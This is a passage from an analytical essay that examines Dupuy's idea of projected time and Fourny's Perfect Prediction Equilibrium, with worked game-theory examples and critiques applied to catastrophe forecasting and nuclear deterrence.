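Newcomb's predictor has no stake in what the agent does. In most of the situations Dupuy cares about, the people who foresee an act also act themselves, and they gain or lose by the result. In a 2000 paper, he asked what would happen in games between one-boxers, each of whom assumes that the others have foreseen her move and would have foreseen any other move she might have made. He worked through some simple games and conjectured what would hold in general. Fourny and colleagues later turned the idea into an exact theory.

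### Backward induction and its paradox

One of those simple games is the assurance game. In Fourny's version, Peter is a baker and Mary is a customer. Peter moves first. He can stop and keep his bread, or he can trust Mary and hand her a loaf. If he trusts her, she can reciprocate by paying or betray him by walking off. The payoffs rank the outcomes for each of them:

| | Peter | Mary |
|---|---|---|
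| Peter stops | 0 | 0 |
| Peter trusts, Mary betrays | −1 | 2 |
| Peter trusts, Mary reciprocates | 1 | 1 |

Game theorists usually solve a game like this by backward induction, starting from the end. Once Mary has the loaf, she does better by betraying Peter, which gives her 2 instead of 1. Peter can work this out, so he is choosing between −1 and 0, and he stops. Both get 0, although both would have preferred the exchange. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by changing only their own plan.

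Here Peter correctly predicts what Mary will do. The difference from Dupuy's approach is that when her turn comes, Mary takes Peter's move as given, just as the two-boxer takes the contents of the opaque box as given.

Longer games make backward induction look stranger. In the take-or-leave game, a referee puts dollars on a table one at a time, and two players take turns. A player can take the money, which ends the game, or leave it, in which case the referee adds a dollar and the other player has a turn. Fourny and colleagues adjust the rules so that the loser also gets more as the game goes on. With five dollars, the payoffs could be:

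| | Peter | Mary |
|---|---|---|
| Peter takes at turn 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mary takes at turn 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Peter takes at turn 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Mary takes at turn 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Peter takes at turn 5 | 5 | 3 |

At turn 4, Mary would take the money, because she would rather have 4 than wait for 3. Peter would therefore take it at turn 3, Mary at turn 2, and Peter at turn 1. He leaves with 1 and she gets nothing, although he would have had 5 and she 3 if both had kept waiting.

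Peter takes the first dollar because of what Mary would do at turn 2, which depends on what he would do at turn 3, and so on. At each turn he assumes that the player is rational and knows that the other is too. But rational players who know this about each other never get past turn 1. If Mary did find two dollars in front of her, she would have just seen Peter leave the first dollar, which by this reasoning no rational player does. She might conclude that he would do the same again, and leave the two dollars in the hope of a bigger pot. If Peter can foresee that, he has a reason to leave the first dollar after all.

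This is the backward induction paradox. In the take-or-leave game it amounts to a contradiction, according to a 1992 result by Philip Reny that Fourny and colleagues cite. Reny showed that the players' rationality cannot be common knowledge at any point off the predicted path. (Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.)

Game theorists disagree about what follows. Robert Aumann proved in 1995 that players whose rationality is common knowledge will play as backward induction requires. Stalnaker, one of the founders of causal decision theory, denied this because he thought Aumann had confused causal with evidential independence. Leaving the first dollar does not cause Peter to be irrational at turn 3, but it may be evidence that he will be. Joseph Halpern argued in 2001 that both were right, because they understood the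 sentence "if play were to reach this point, the player there would be rational" differently. Only Stalnaker's reading allows an unexpected move to change what the players think of each other.

Fourny and colleagues attribute the problem to the assumption that a player can treat all earlier moves as fixed, whatever she does next. In the game's solution, Mary never gets a turn, so if she is deliberating at turn 2, she cannot know the full solution.

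### Preemption and rational choice

The Perfect Prediction Equilibrium is an outcome that the players would still play towards if it were common knowledge from the start. It is a fixed point, since it comes about even though everyone has foreseen it and has had the chance to react.

To find it, the players cross out outcomes that could not happen if the players foresaw them. By the principle of *preemption*, a player crosses out an outcome if a different move would guarantee him a better one. By the principle of *rational choice*, he makes a move if every remaining outcome it could lead to is better for him than every remaining outcome of any other move. The players start at the first move and apply the principles only at points they know the game will reach, so their reasoning avoids the paradox.

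In the assurance game it runs as follows:

1. Suppose everyone knows that the game will end with Mary betraying Peter. Peter would get −1. He can secure 0 by stopping, so he stops, and Mary never has the chance to betray him. The supposition defeats itself, and the players cross out betrayal.
2. Two outcomes remain. Peter gets 0 if he stops and 1 if he trusts Mary, so by rational choice he trusts her.
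3. Mary's branch has only one outcome left, so she reciprocates.
4. Now suppose everyone knows that the game will end with 1 for each. Peter has no reason to stop, and the forecast comes true.

Fourny and colleagues compare the foreseen betrayal to a time traveller killing his own grandfather. If he succeeded, he would never have been born to make the trip.

Dupuy's original version of the argument needs only two conditions. Write S for "Peter stops", B for "Mary betrays him" and R for "Mary reciprocates":

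- B → S
- not B → R

If B were true, S would be true as well. But Peter does not stop in a game that ends in betrayal, so B is false and R follows. The supposition that Peter stops helps to rule out betrayal, although he never stops. Fourny and colleagues see no paradox in this, because a false supposition can imply anything.

The condition "not B → R" is harder to accept, because Step 1 shows only that betrayal cannot be the outcome everyone foresees, not that Mary would reciprocate if Peter trusted her. Suppose everyone knows that Peter will stop, and that he is right to stop because Mary *would* betray him. Then betrayal does not happen, nobody is surprised, and nobody has a reason to act differently. So the outcome in which each gets 0 also appears to be a fixed point.

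To rule out the outcome in which Peter stops, the players must foresee each other's choices in other possible worlds as well as the actual one. Fourny's *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) assumes, for a related class of games, that the players are rational and know what the others will do in every possible world. This makes both players essential predictors in Dupuy's sense. No such world contains a betrayal, because Peter would have foreseen it and stopped. So in the closest world in which Peter trusts Mary, she reciprocates. If Peter stops, he gets 0 when he could have had 1, which is irrational.

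Players sometimes have to apply the two principles over several rounds. In one of Fourny and colleagues' examples, Peter chooses between a branch whose outcomes are worth −1 and 1 to him and a branch whose outcomes are worth 0, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Neither branch's outcomes are all better than the other's. The second branch guarantees him at least 0, so he crosses out the −1. The first branch now guarantees him 1, so he crosses out the 0. Every outcome left on the second branch is worth more than 1, so he chooses that branch.

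With the same back-and-forth reasoning, the take-or-leave game continues to its last turn. Peter can secure 1 at turn 1, so he rules out the outcome in which Mary takes the money at turn 2 and leaves him with 0. Every later outcome that remains gives him more than 1, so he leaves the dollar. Mary leaves the money at turn 2 because taking it is no longer a possible outcome. At turn 3 Peter can secure 3, which rules out Mary taking the money at turn 4, so both leave it again. Peter takes five dollars at turn 5 and Mary gets 3.

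### What the theorems guarantee

Dupuy conjectured in 2000 that every game has exactly one outcome of this kind and that it is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other outcome would be better for one player without being worse for another. Fourny and colleagues proved this for finite game trees in which the players can see every earlier move, nobody is indifferent between two outcomes, and there are no chance events. They write the proofs for two players but say that having more players makes no great difference.

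To prove that there is exactly one such outcome, suppose that outcomes remain on two or more branches when a player has to move. She can cross out the outcome she likes least, because everything left on some other branch is better for her. She can repeat this until only one branch has any outcomes left, and she never crosses out her favourite, because no other move could secure her something better. The next player does the same on that branch, and so on until one outcome remains. The proof fails if ties are allowed, because a player might like two outcomes on different branches equally little, and then neither would preempt the other.

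The final outcome is Pareto optimal because players eliminate an outcome only when it gives one of them less than that player can secure. If an eliminated outcome were better for both players than the final one, the final one would give that player even less, so they would have eliminated it too.

The proofs also give a quick way to compute the solution. The player whose turn it is moves to the branch that contains her favourite remaining outcome. She then crosses out every outcome on that branch that she likes less than the best outcome on any other branch. Peter's opening move therefore depends only on his own preferences.

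This gives an advantage to whoever moves first, and the other player can lose by it. Fourny and colleagues go through all 18 games in which Peter can stop or go on and Mary, if he goes on, chooses between two outcomes. Backward induction and perfect prediction agree in 15. In one of the other three, which ranks the outcomes as the assurance game does, perfect prediction is better for both players. In the remaining two it is worse for Mary. Here is one of them, with names added for her options:

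| | Peter | Mary |
|---|---|---|
| Peter stops | 1 | 2 |
| Peter goes on, Mary resists | 0 | 1 |
| Peter goes on, Mary yields | 2 | 0 |

By backward induction, Peter stops because he expects Mary to resist, and she gets her favourite outcome. Under perfect prediction, he rules out her resisting, because that would give him 0 and he can get 1 by stopping. The only possibility left if he goes on is that she yields, so he goes on. Mary yields and gets the worst of the three outcomes, although resisting would have given her more.

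The result is still Pareto optimal, because any change would be worse for Peter. But any outcome that one player likes best is Pareto optimal, however badly the other fares. Fourny counts Pareto optimality as a reason to prefer this kind of rationality, if people could choose which kind to have. People who expected to play many different games, sometimes moving first and sometimes second, might agree with him, but Mary has no reason to if she expects to play this one.

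### Simultaneous and hidden moves

Douglas Hofstadter had already proposed something similar for games in which players choose at the same time. The best known of these is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can cooperate or defect. Peter's payoff comes first:

| | Mary cooperates | Mary defects |
|---|---|---|
| Peter cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Peter defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so in the Nash equilibrium both defect and each gets 1. Hofstadter argued in 1983 that this analysis overlooks the players' knowledge that they face the same problem. If reasoning settles the answer, it settles the same answer for both, so the only possible outcomes are those in which they choose alike, and mutual cooperation is the better of these. He called players who take this into account *superrational*. Their choices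 match without communicating, for the same reason that two people doing the same sum get the same result.

The argument works only for games that look the same from both sides. Fourny (2017) extends it to others by replacing the appeal to symmetry with rounds of elimination. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can secure 1 by defecting, so the players cross out the two outcomes that give one of them 0. Then cooperating secures 2, because the only remaining outcome in which a player cooperates is the one in which both do. The players cross out mutual defection, which leaves mutual cooperation. In another game, two people can each put a dollar into a pot that grows by half and is then shared equally. By the same method, both contribute everything and get $1.50, whereas in the Nash equilibrium both keep their dollar.

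Games with simultaneous moves, however, are not guaranteed to have a solution. Fourny proves that a game without ties has at most one solution, called the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium, and that it is Pareto optimal if it exists. He sampled 12 million games in which each player had three options, and 9 million had such an equilibrium.

A familiar coordination problem has none. Peter prefers a concert and Mary a football match, but each would rather be with the other than alone. They choose separately:

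| | Mary goes to the concert | Mary goes to the match |
|---|---|---|
| Peter goes to the concert | 4, 3 | 2, 2 |
| Peter goes to the match | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |

Peter and Mary can each secure 2 by going to the event they prefer, so they cross out the outcome 1, 1. Peter can then secure 3 by going to the match and Mary can secure 3 by going to the concert, so they cross out 2, 2. This leaves only the two outcomes in which they meet. If both knew they would meet at the match, Peter would go to the concert, where the only remaining outcome gives him 4. If both knew they would meet at the concert, Mary would go to the match for the same reason. Each outcome rules out the other, so none is left. If Peter chose first and Mary could see his choice, the conflict would be resolved and they would meet at the concert.

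Fourny's *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (2019) covers both kinds of game with a single definition, which also applies when players can see some earlier moves but not others. In Minkowski spacetime, the setting of Einstein's special relativity, some events are too far apart for a signal to pass between them, and decisions separated in this way count as simultaneous. Here too, a game without ties has either no solution or exactly one, which is Pareto optimal. Dupuy's conjecture that a solution always exists therefore depends on players being able to see what the others have done.

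Halpern and Rafael Pass start from a weaker assumption than perfect foresight. Their "translucent" players think that if they change their plans, the others might find out and react. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who thinks this may reasonably cooperate, but she may also reasonably defect. To make cooperation the only rational choice, Fourny has to assume that each player is certain the others would have foreseen whatever she did.

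### Whether Mary would betray Peter

An obvious objection to the theory is that once Peter has handed over the loaf, Mary gets 2 by leaving without paying and only 1 by paying. Peter trusted her because the players had ruled out betrayal in their reasoning, but that does not prevent her from leaving.

Fourny and colleagues reply that a one-boxing Mary does not treat Peter's trust as given. If she were going to walk off with his bread, he would have foreseen it and kept the bread, so she would not have it. The decision to betray him is therefore inconsistent with the situation in which she would make it. She rules that decision out first, then compares the payoffs of the remaining options and chooses the best. Fourny insists that she is as selfish as any other player in game theory, and that people who think she is being kind have missed this. He also relates her attitude to a maxim of Dupuy's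 in the style of Kant: never do something that you could not have done if others had foreseen it.

The reply goes further than Dupuy's argument for one-boxing. With an essential predictor, Newcomb's agent has two consistent histories to compare, one for each choice. No consistent history contains Mary's betrayal, so she has nothing to compare with paying. *Contingent free choice* (Fourny 2019) defines an agent as free if she could have acted otherwise, meaning that there is a possible world in which she does. By that definition, Newcomb's agent is free to take either option, but Mary is not free to betray Peter once he has trusted her.

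Fourny denies that excluding an option takes away anyone's free will. If a player chose it, he says, that would show that she was not rational in the relevant sense or had not acted on what she knew. The theory stays consistent because it then describes only worlds where nobody leaves with the bread. But this gives Mary no reason to stay. She already has what Peter's trust could bring her, and she is like a Newcomb agent who can see the million in a transparent box.

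Her case also depends on Peter's being infallible in a way that Newcomb's problem does not. Suppose the payoffs measure how much Mary values each outcome, and that Peter judges customers correctly with probability p. Before he decides, her prospects depend on what kind of customer she is:

- a customer who pays: p × 1
- a customer who walks off: (1 − p) × 2

If p is greater than two-thirds, it is better to be the kind of person who pays. But once Mary has the loaf, paying is worth 1 and walking off is worth 2, whatever p is. Even a judge of character who is right 99 times in 100 gives some loaves to thieves, and Mary would be one of them if she walked off. This comparison fails only when p is exactly 1, because then nobody who would walk off gets a loaf. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, a predictor only slightly better than a coin toss was enough to give one-boxing the higher conditional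 expectation.

The theory requires only a belief in perfect foresight, and someone who thinks that others can foresee her choices may well be less inclined to cheat. But Mary would have to be certain that Peter could not have misjudged her this time, and stay certain even once she had the loaf and could leave.

Fourny takes the fact that people pay for their bread as evidence that some of them reason as his theory describes. He grants that fear of the law explains part of it, but answers that many people are honest even when nobody could punish them. That is true, but a person who dislikes cheating does not rank the outcomes as Mary does. She prefers paying to taking the loaf without paying, so backward induction predicts that Peter trusts her and she pays. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by telling some customers that Peter had studied them before trusting them and others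 that he had tossed a coin. Payment should fall sharply after the coin toss if people pay because they think Peter foresaw their choice, but hardly change if they pay because they dislike cheating.

The calculation with p suggests a better defence of honesty. Before she enters the shop, Mary has good reason to make herself into someone who will pay. Fourny and colleagues note that even two-boxers could use the Perfect Prediction Equilibrium to choose the terms of a contract, which would bind them to an outcome they could not otherwise reach. Players can also commit themselves by submitting computer programs that can read each other's code. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that such players can cooperate without fear of betrayal, and Fourny acknowledges that the reasoning there is ordinary. In all these cases the commitment comes before the other player's decision and is one of its causes.

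This defence does not support the equilibrium in general, as the game of resisting and yielding shows. If Mary is someone who resists, a Peter who judges her correctly stops, and she gets 2. If he misjudges her and goes on, she still gets 1. If she is someone who yields, a Peter who judges her correctly goes on, and she gets nothing. Resisting is the better policy whenever p is greater than one-third, and it is also the better act once Peter has gone on. A one-boxer who asks what Peter would have foreseen should therefore resist. Fourny and colleagues have her yield because they hold that her resistance would be inconsistent with Peter's having gone on. They therefore do not let her consider that the past would have been better had she chosen otherwise, which is the consideration that makes one-boxing attractive in Newcomb's problem.

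## From taking one box to a catastrophe that is fixed yet averted

Dupuy thinks that the dependence the one-boxer sees between her choice and yesterday's forecast holds wherever people act on what they expect to happen, and he bases a general conception of time on it. Fourny and colleagues speak of "the past's reaction function", meaning that the past depends on the anticipated future, as the predictor's forecast did on the choice.

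Most real forecasts differ from the predictor's because people hear them. Newcomb's agent does not learn the forecast before she chooses, so it cannot influence her. When a government forecasts next year's economic growth, firms may invest because of the forecast, and their investment helps produce the growth. A forecaster who wants to be right therefore has to find a fixed point, a future that people will still bring about after hearing the forecast.

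### Occurring time and projected time

Dupuy calls the ordinary view of time "occurring time" and draws it as a decision tree. The past is a single trunk, the future divides at every decision, and history follows one path through the branches. He draws projected time as a loop, in which the past anticipates the future and reacts to it, and the reaction brings that future about. Shores (2022), in *Diabolical Diagramming*, pieces together from several of Dupuy's books what depends on what in each:

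| | Occurring time | Projected time |
|---|---|---|
| If someone acted differently now, the past | would be the same | would have been different |
| If someone acted differently now, the future | would be different | would be the same |
| An event that never happens | may have been possible | was impossible |
| Announcing a disaster | a warning | a prediction |

In occurring time, a disaster that people prevent remains something that could have happened. Whoever announced it was describing what would happen if nobody acted, so the announcement need not come true. Dupuy compares such announcements to traffic reports that keep drivers off roads that would otherwise be jammed.

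In *The War That Must Not Occur* (2023), Dupuy argues that warning people that a catastrophe is possible is too weak. If it is only possible, then its non-occurrence is equally possible, and people's wish to delay it will not be strong enough. The French philosopher Henri Bergson recalled that before August 1914 war with Germany had seemed to him both probable and impossible, and that when it came he marvelled at how easily it had become real. Dupuy thinks people usually experience catastrophes this way. They do not believe in one until it has happened, and if they prevent it, they conclude that the effort was unnecessary.

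In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, Dupuy shows what he wants instead by retelling a parable by the German philosopher Günther Anders. Noah, tired of warning people who ignore him, puts on sackcloth and ashes as if he had lost a child. He tells the crowd he is mourning them, because they died in a flood that took place tomorrow. That evening a carpenter comes to help him build the ark, "so that it may become false". Noah's listeners act because he speaks of the flood as already settled, looking back on it from afterward.

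The second row of the table is the hardest to accept. Shores explains it with Oedipus, whose parents tried to escape the prophecy and failed, so that his fate would have been the same whatever they did. But Shores also asks how the future can depend *causally* on what people do now without depending on it counterfactually. Dupuy accepts that present actions produce the future, and saying that a wall kept the water out ordinarily implies that the water would have come in without it. An outcome can be guaranteed by some other route, as it was for Oedipus, but Dupuy gives no reason to think that the future of the climate is like that. A two-boxer who imagines choosing differently holds the forecast fixed, whereas someone reasoning in projected time holds the outcome fixed, which is a stranger thing to do when deciding whether to build a wall.

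### The Master Argument

If the future is fixed and whatever never happens is impossible, it is hard to see what freedom people have left. Dupuy approaches this question through one of the oldest puzzles about possibility, the Master Argument of Diodorus Cronus, a Greek logician who died around 284 BCE. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Diodorus Cronus*, the main report of it comes from the Stoic Epictetus, who lists three premises that cannot all be true:

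1. Every truth about the past is necessary.
2. Nothing impossible follows from something possible.
3. Something is possible that is not true now and never will be.

Nobody knows exactly how Diodorus derived the contradiction, but the encyclopedia offers a tentative reconstruction. Suppose a woman never trained in gymnastics as a child, is not an Olympic gymnast and never will be. Suppose also that she could still become one. Her becoming one would imply that she trained as a child, which the first premise makes impossible now, because she didn't. Something impossible would then follow from something possible, which the second premise forbids. So she cannot become an Olympic gymnast, and the same reasoning applies to anything else that never happens.

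Diodorus kept the first two premises and gave up the third. For him, the possible is what is or will be true, so a man can be in Corinth only if he is there or will be one day. The Stoic Chrysippus rejected the second premise, and the dialectician Panthoides rejected the first.

Dupuy claims to have found a new solution. He mentions it in a note in *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse* without naming the premise he rejects, but he is more explicit in an essay that the editors of *Inference* translated and adapted. There he follows Plantinga in denying that all past truths are necessary, which leaves room for counterfactual power over the past. He therefore rejects the first premise, as Panthoides did, and his one-boxer has to reject it too.

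Rejecting the first premise is enough to dissolve the puzzle, so Dupuy could have kept the third and allowed that some possibilities are never realized. Instead, the 2005 paper endorses Diodorus's conclusion for projected time, where any event that is neither present nor future is impossible. Dupuy has rejected a premise that Diodorus used to derive this conclusion, so he has to assume the conclusion as part of what he means by a fixed future. In the *Inference* essay he explains that the conclusion is dangerous because anyone who wants to prevent a catastrophe must believe that it is possible. Diodorus's view would make deterring a nuclear war useless if the war will happen and irrelevant if it will not.

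Dupuy responds by letting the truth about what is possible change with time. Until a catastrophe happens, it is possible for it not to happen, but once it has happened, it has always been necessary. Shores quotes a schematic case from Dupuy in which an object has a property until a certain moment, after which it has *never* had it. The view may be consistent, but it restores much of the openness that projected time removed from the future. A person deciding today faces a catastrophe that may or may not happen, just as she does on the branching view, and the difference appears only in retrospect.

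### Planners and killer judges

Dupuy's best example of a forecast in projected time is French economic planning as Pierre Massé conceived it. Dupuy quotes the economist Roger Guesnerie, who says the planners sought an image of the future "sufficiently optimistic to be desirable" and credible enough to prompt the actions that would bring it about. They consulted industry and published a forecast of the economy some years ahead. If firms believed that their customers and suppliers would expand as the forecast described, each had reason to expand too, and the forecast came true. Dupuy finds the same structure in forecasts of inflation and elections.

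The example fits the tree as well as the loop. The published plan preceded the growth and helped cause it, and an economist who believes in branching futures can look for a self-fulfilling forecast by asking what would follow each announcement. If the planners had persuaded firms of a more modest forecast, growth would presumably have been lower. So the future in Dupuy's example depends counterfactually on what people did beforehand, and calling it fixed can only mean that the planners settled on one self-consistent future and everyone then counted on it.

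Dupuy's paradox is the killer judge, a figure he finds in Voltaire's *Zadig* and Philip K. Dick's story "The Minority Report". The judge knows who is destined to commit a murder and kills them first, so the murders he foresaw never take place. The biblical prophet Jonah had a similar difficulty. According to Shores, Dupuy thinks Jonah fled from his mission because he expected the people of Nineveh to repent and be spared, which would make him a false prophet. Dupuy also uses the example of a financial crash. If traders knew when the market was going to collapse, they would sell at once, and it would collapse on the day they learned the date.

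These cases differ from planning in the direction of people's reactions. In the simplest version, where people either believe a forecast completely or not at all, the possibilities are:

| Public forecast | The plan's target | A catastrophe people could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| It will happen | Firms invest, and it happens | People act, and it does not happen |
| It will not happen | Firms hold back, and it does not happen | People relax, and it happens |

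The forecast that the target will be met and the forecast that it will be missed are both fixed points, and the planners' task is to get people to settle on the better one. Neither forecast about the catastrophe is a fixed point. If people believe it will happen and prevent it, their belief turns out to be false, and so does the belief that they are safe. Dupuy concludes that the catastrophe cannot be the fixed point, because the signals it sent back from the future would trigger the actions that prevent it.

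### An accident of probability ε

Dupuy solves the problem by leaving a flaw in the loop. He adapts Guesnerie's formula so that the image of the future must be repulsive and credible enough to make people prevent it from coming true, "barring an accident". He gives the accident a small or very small probability, ε (epsilon). Deterrence then works with probability 1 − ε, and it works *because* there is a probability ε that it will fail. If ε were zero, the catastrophe would have no place in the future, nobody would have anything to fear, and deterrence would collapse.

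Dupuy is claiming more than the branching view's truism that deterrence works with probability 1 − ε if it fails with probability ε. He denies that the mere *possibility* of an accident keeps people careful, because projected time has no forks and so no unrealized possibilities. He writes that the accident is part of the future, rather like a slip of the pen. The future therefore contains both the catastrophe and its non-occurrence, which he compares to a quantum superposition.

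Dupuy's argument depends heavily on the comparison with quantum superposition. If the accident is part of the future, it seems that it will happen, with probability 1. If it never happens, it was not part of the future, and people feared something impossible. Dupuy avoids this dilemma by treating the future as indeterminate until the present settles it. He distinguishes this from not knowing a future that is already determinate. Physicists can justify such a distinction in quantum mechanics because superposed states interfere, producing patterns that ignorance of the actual state could not explain. Dupuy points to nothing in human affairs that corresponds to this interference.

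Dupuy also seems to have grown wary of assigning the accident a probability. In a note to the introduction of *The War That Must Not Occur*, he says he uses the phrase "degree of future necessity" for the worst outcome in order to avoid the notion of probability, which he thinks has no validity in this context. But the repair was attractive because it included the claim that the accident is very unlikely. Without that claim, a future that includes both the catastrophe and its absence could just as easily be one in which people probably die.

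### Whether foresight makes a nuclear threat credible

Dupuy applies his philosophy of catastrophe mainly to nuclear deterrence. In *On the Rationality and Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence*, Dupuy (2021) sets out two standard arguments that it cannot work. The first is that a country that has already suffered a first strike would gain nothing by retaliating and bringing about mutual annihilation, so its threat to do so is not credible. The second is that a deterrent, like punishment for crime, normally has to fail occasionally to show people what happens when they ignore it, but even one failure of nuclear deterrence would be too many. Some strategists answer that the weapons deter merely by existing. As Lewis put it, "You don't tangle with tigers". Dupuy says he drew on Lewis's metaphysics, while departing from it, to prove that this doctrine requires a future in which events happen necessarily.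 He adds that a state which deters in this way has in a sense already killed its victims, so merely possessing the weapons is a moral abomination.

Since he thinks the paradoxes of deterrence disappear in projected time, it is worth checking what happens when the Perfect Prediction Equilibrium, the outcome that players still reach when all of them foresee it, meets a nuclear threat. The following calculation is independent of Dupuy's and its payoffs are only illustrative. State A can refrain or attack, and if it attacks, state B can yield or retaliate:

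| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 0 | 0 |
| A attacks, B yields | 1 | −1 |
| A attacks, B retaliates | −100 | −100 |

A can secure 0 by refraining, so by the principle of preemption the players cross out retaliation, which would give A −100. If A attacks, the only outcome left is that B yields, which gives A 1. Since 1 is more than 0, A attacks by the principle of rational choice, and B yields. Backward induction gives the same answer, because B prefers −1 to −100 once A has attacked.

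Perfect foresight therefore rules out retaliation, just as it ruled out Mary's betrayal in the assurance game. Ruling out betrayal benefited both players, but without the prospect of retaliation, A has nothing to fear and the threat still fails.

Letting the foresight be slightly imperfect brings the threat back. Suppose B can settle in advance whether it is a state that retaliates, and A judges correctly with probability 1 − ε. A retaliating B suffers only when A misjudges it, and a yielding B suffers only when A judges it correctly:

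- B retaliates: −100 × ε
- B yields: −1 × (1 − ε)

Retaliating is the better policy when 100ε is smaller than 1 − ε, that is, when ε is below 1/101, or just under one per cent. If ε is half a per cent, B's expected payoff is −0.5 from a policy of retaliating and −0.995 from a policy of yielding. If ε is two per cent, the expected payoffs are −2 and −0.98. This ε, like Dupuy's, is the probability that deterrence fails, but here it has to be small for the policy to be worth its risk. The calculation gives no reason to think that deterrence works because it sometimes fails, and B would be better off if it never failed.

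A different probability deters A, namely the probability r that A gives to B retaliating if attacked. Attacking is then worth (1 − r) × 1 − 100r, or 1 − 101r, which is negative once r exceeds 1/101. Even a suicidal threat therefore deters A if A is less than 99 per cent sure that B would not carry it out, and the lack of past nuclear exchanges to learn from makes such confidence harder to reach. This is a simple way to understand Lewis's tiger. But if deterrence succeeds, the attack never comes, and r belongs to a branch that A avoids. A can therefore have reason to fear a nuclear war that is nowhere in the actual future. Dupuy rules out this explanation by denying that there are branches, and that denial obliges him to put the catastrophe itself into the future.

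Dupuy also cannot use the theorems about perfect prediction here, because an accident is a chance move and they exclude chance moves, as does the later theory in *Kripke Semantics of the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium* (2018). Accidents fit badly with perfect foresight. If A foresaw how every accident would turn out, it would attack except when doing so would set off retaliation. One could replace the accident with its average payoff, but the players would then foresee only the odds, and the game would no longer be perfectly transparent to them.

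### A forecast that allows for its own effect

The killer judge's problem looks different if the forecast is a probability. In a separate example, scientists announce a probability q that a catastrophe will happen, and people respond so that its actual probability becomes 0.9 − 0.8q. If people hear that there is no danger, they do nothing and the risk is 0.9. If they hear that the catastrophe is certain, they do all they can and the risk falls to 0.1.

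| Public forecast q | Resulting probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 |
| 0.25 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.1 |

The forecast q is correct only where it equals the resulting risk, 0.9 − 0.8q, which gives q = 0.5. There is a fixed point after all, and the future it describes does contain both the catastrophe and its absence, but with equal probability. The only honest forecast therefore leaves people with an even chance of disaster. If Noah instead announced that the catastrophe was certain and people believed him, the risk would fall to 0.1, and his forecast would probably be wrong.

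The lower the forecast, the less people do, so the resulting probability is lowest when the forecast is 1 and everyone does everything possible. A self-consistent forecast equals the resulting probability, so it cannot be below the risk that remains when everyone acts, here 0.1. If full effort removed the danger altogether, so that a forecast of q led to a probability of 0.9 − 0.9q, this lower limit would be zero. The consistent forecast would still be 0.9 divided by 1.9, or about 0.47, because people respond only in proportion to the forecast.

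The consistent forecast can be as small as Dupuy's ε only if full effort brings the risk down to ε and people make that effort on hearing a forecast of only ε. They would have to treat a chance of one in a thousand, say, as they would treat certainty, and yet relax completely if the chance were zero. Dupuy compares this jump at ε = 0 to quantum indeterminacy, but it can be described more simply as a psychological claim that people respond to whether the catastrophe is in the future and hardly at all to how probable it is. Some people may think like that about nuclear war. But Dupuy began from the observation that people ignore disasters that experts consider nearly certain, and he offers no evidence that a very small probability would spur the same people to act because a philosopher had described the accident as actual.

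Nuclear danger also recurs, so it matters whether ε is a risk per year or a risk for all time. A yearly risk of one per cent adds up to about 63 per cent over a century. Dupuy hopes that people can postpone catastrophe for ever, but with any constant yearly risk it happens eventually. The chance of postponing it for ever is above zero only if the yearly risks shrink fast enough for their sum over all future years to be finite. Dupuy seems to see the difficulty when he compares the near misses of the Cold War to a coin that keeps coming up heads. He is right that tails must come up eventually but wrong that it is overdue, because a run of heads does not make tails more likely on the next toss.

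### Readers of the fixed future

The Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek has done most to make the idea known outside France. He called Dupuy "our best theorist of catastrophes" in a comment for the publisher of one of Dupuy's books. Bryar (2024) quotes Žižek's version of the method in *MAD Thinking*, a review of two of Dupuy's books on catastrophe and nuclear war. In this version, people should first accept the catastrophe as their fate, then imagine themselves after it and insert into its past the counterfactual possibilities on which they can act today. Guggenberger (2017), in *Enlightened Doomsaying*, similarly describes people looking back from after the catastrophe and asking what they could have done to prevent it.

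This is good practical advice, and organizations do something similar when they imagine that a project has failed and ask why. But although Žižek uses a fixed future to frighten people, he relies on the branching view to tell them what to do. Asking what people could have done to prevent the catastrophe assumes that another course was open to them and would have led elsewhere, whereas in projected time an event that never happens was never possible.

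Bryar thinks Dupuy's account does for nuclear deterrence what game theory could not. He argues that its logic holds if we treat escalation to mutual destruction as our fate and the failure of that escalation as part of the same reality. He adds that because our fate has the status of an accident, we are free not to commit the error. This is puzzling, since nobody chooses an accident. People can make accidents rarer, for example by taking missiles off high alert, but the reason to do so is the ordinary one that it lowers the risk. In a letter to *Inference* (2018), a critic of Dupuy's essay found his reasoning subtle but deeply troubling because, like seventy years of strategic thought, it leaves people stuck with the danger forever.

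Shores explains how Dupuy tries to avoid fixing the catastrophe itself. Dupuy instead fixes a later moment by which it will necessarily have happened, and leaves the date of the catastrophe vague. If people reach that moment unharmed, the prediction becomes false from then on, though it was true when it was made. Shores wonders whether a record of such predictions alongside what actually happened would amount to a branching history. He also considers a simpler version in which the catastrophe is certain but has no date, and people can keep postponing it.

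Shores's main objection concerns motivation. Dupuy expects people to coordinate on a shared image of the future, but companies that profit from fossil fuels do not want to share it, and some rich people are preparing shelters for themselves. People without power may give up when the future is described as fixed and their opponents seem to control it. Shores prefers a branching view, which he develops from the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze, because people fighting against long odds need to believe that the outcome is undecided. He also reports a criticism by the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas that people may need to have lived through a severe catastrophe before they can fear one enough, which is the experience they are trying to avoid.

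In a note, Shores asks why Dupuy does not fix a future *without* the catastrophe, as the French planners fixed a prosperous one. Forecasting only that the catastrophe will not happen fails, because people relax. But a forecast could also include what people will do, for example that the town will build the wall and the flood will do no harm. If each person is willing to contribute as long as the others do, that forecast is a fixed point, and it requires neither an accident nor a predicted catastrophe that never arrives. If people would rather let others pay for the wall, the forecast fails, and the town's problem is getting them to pay.

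## Evidential decision theory and the choice as evidence

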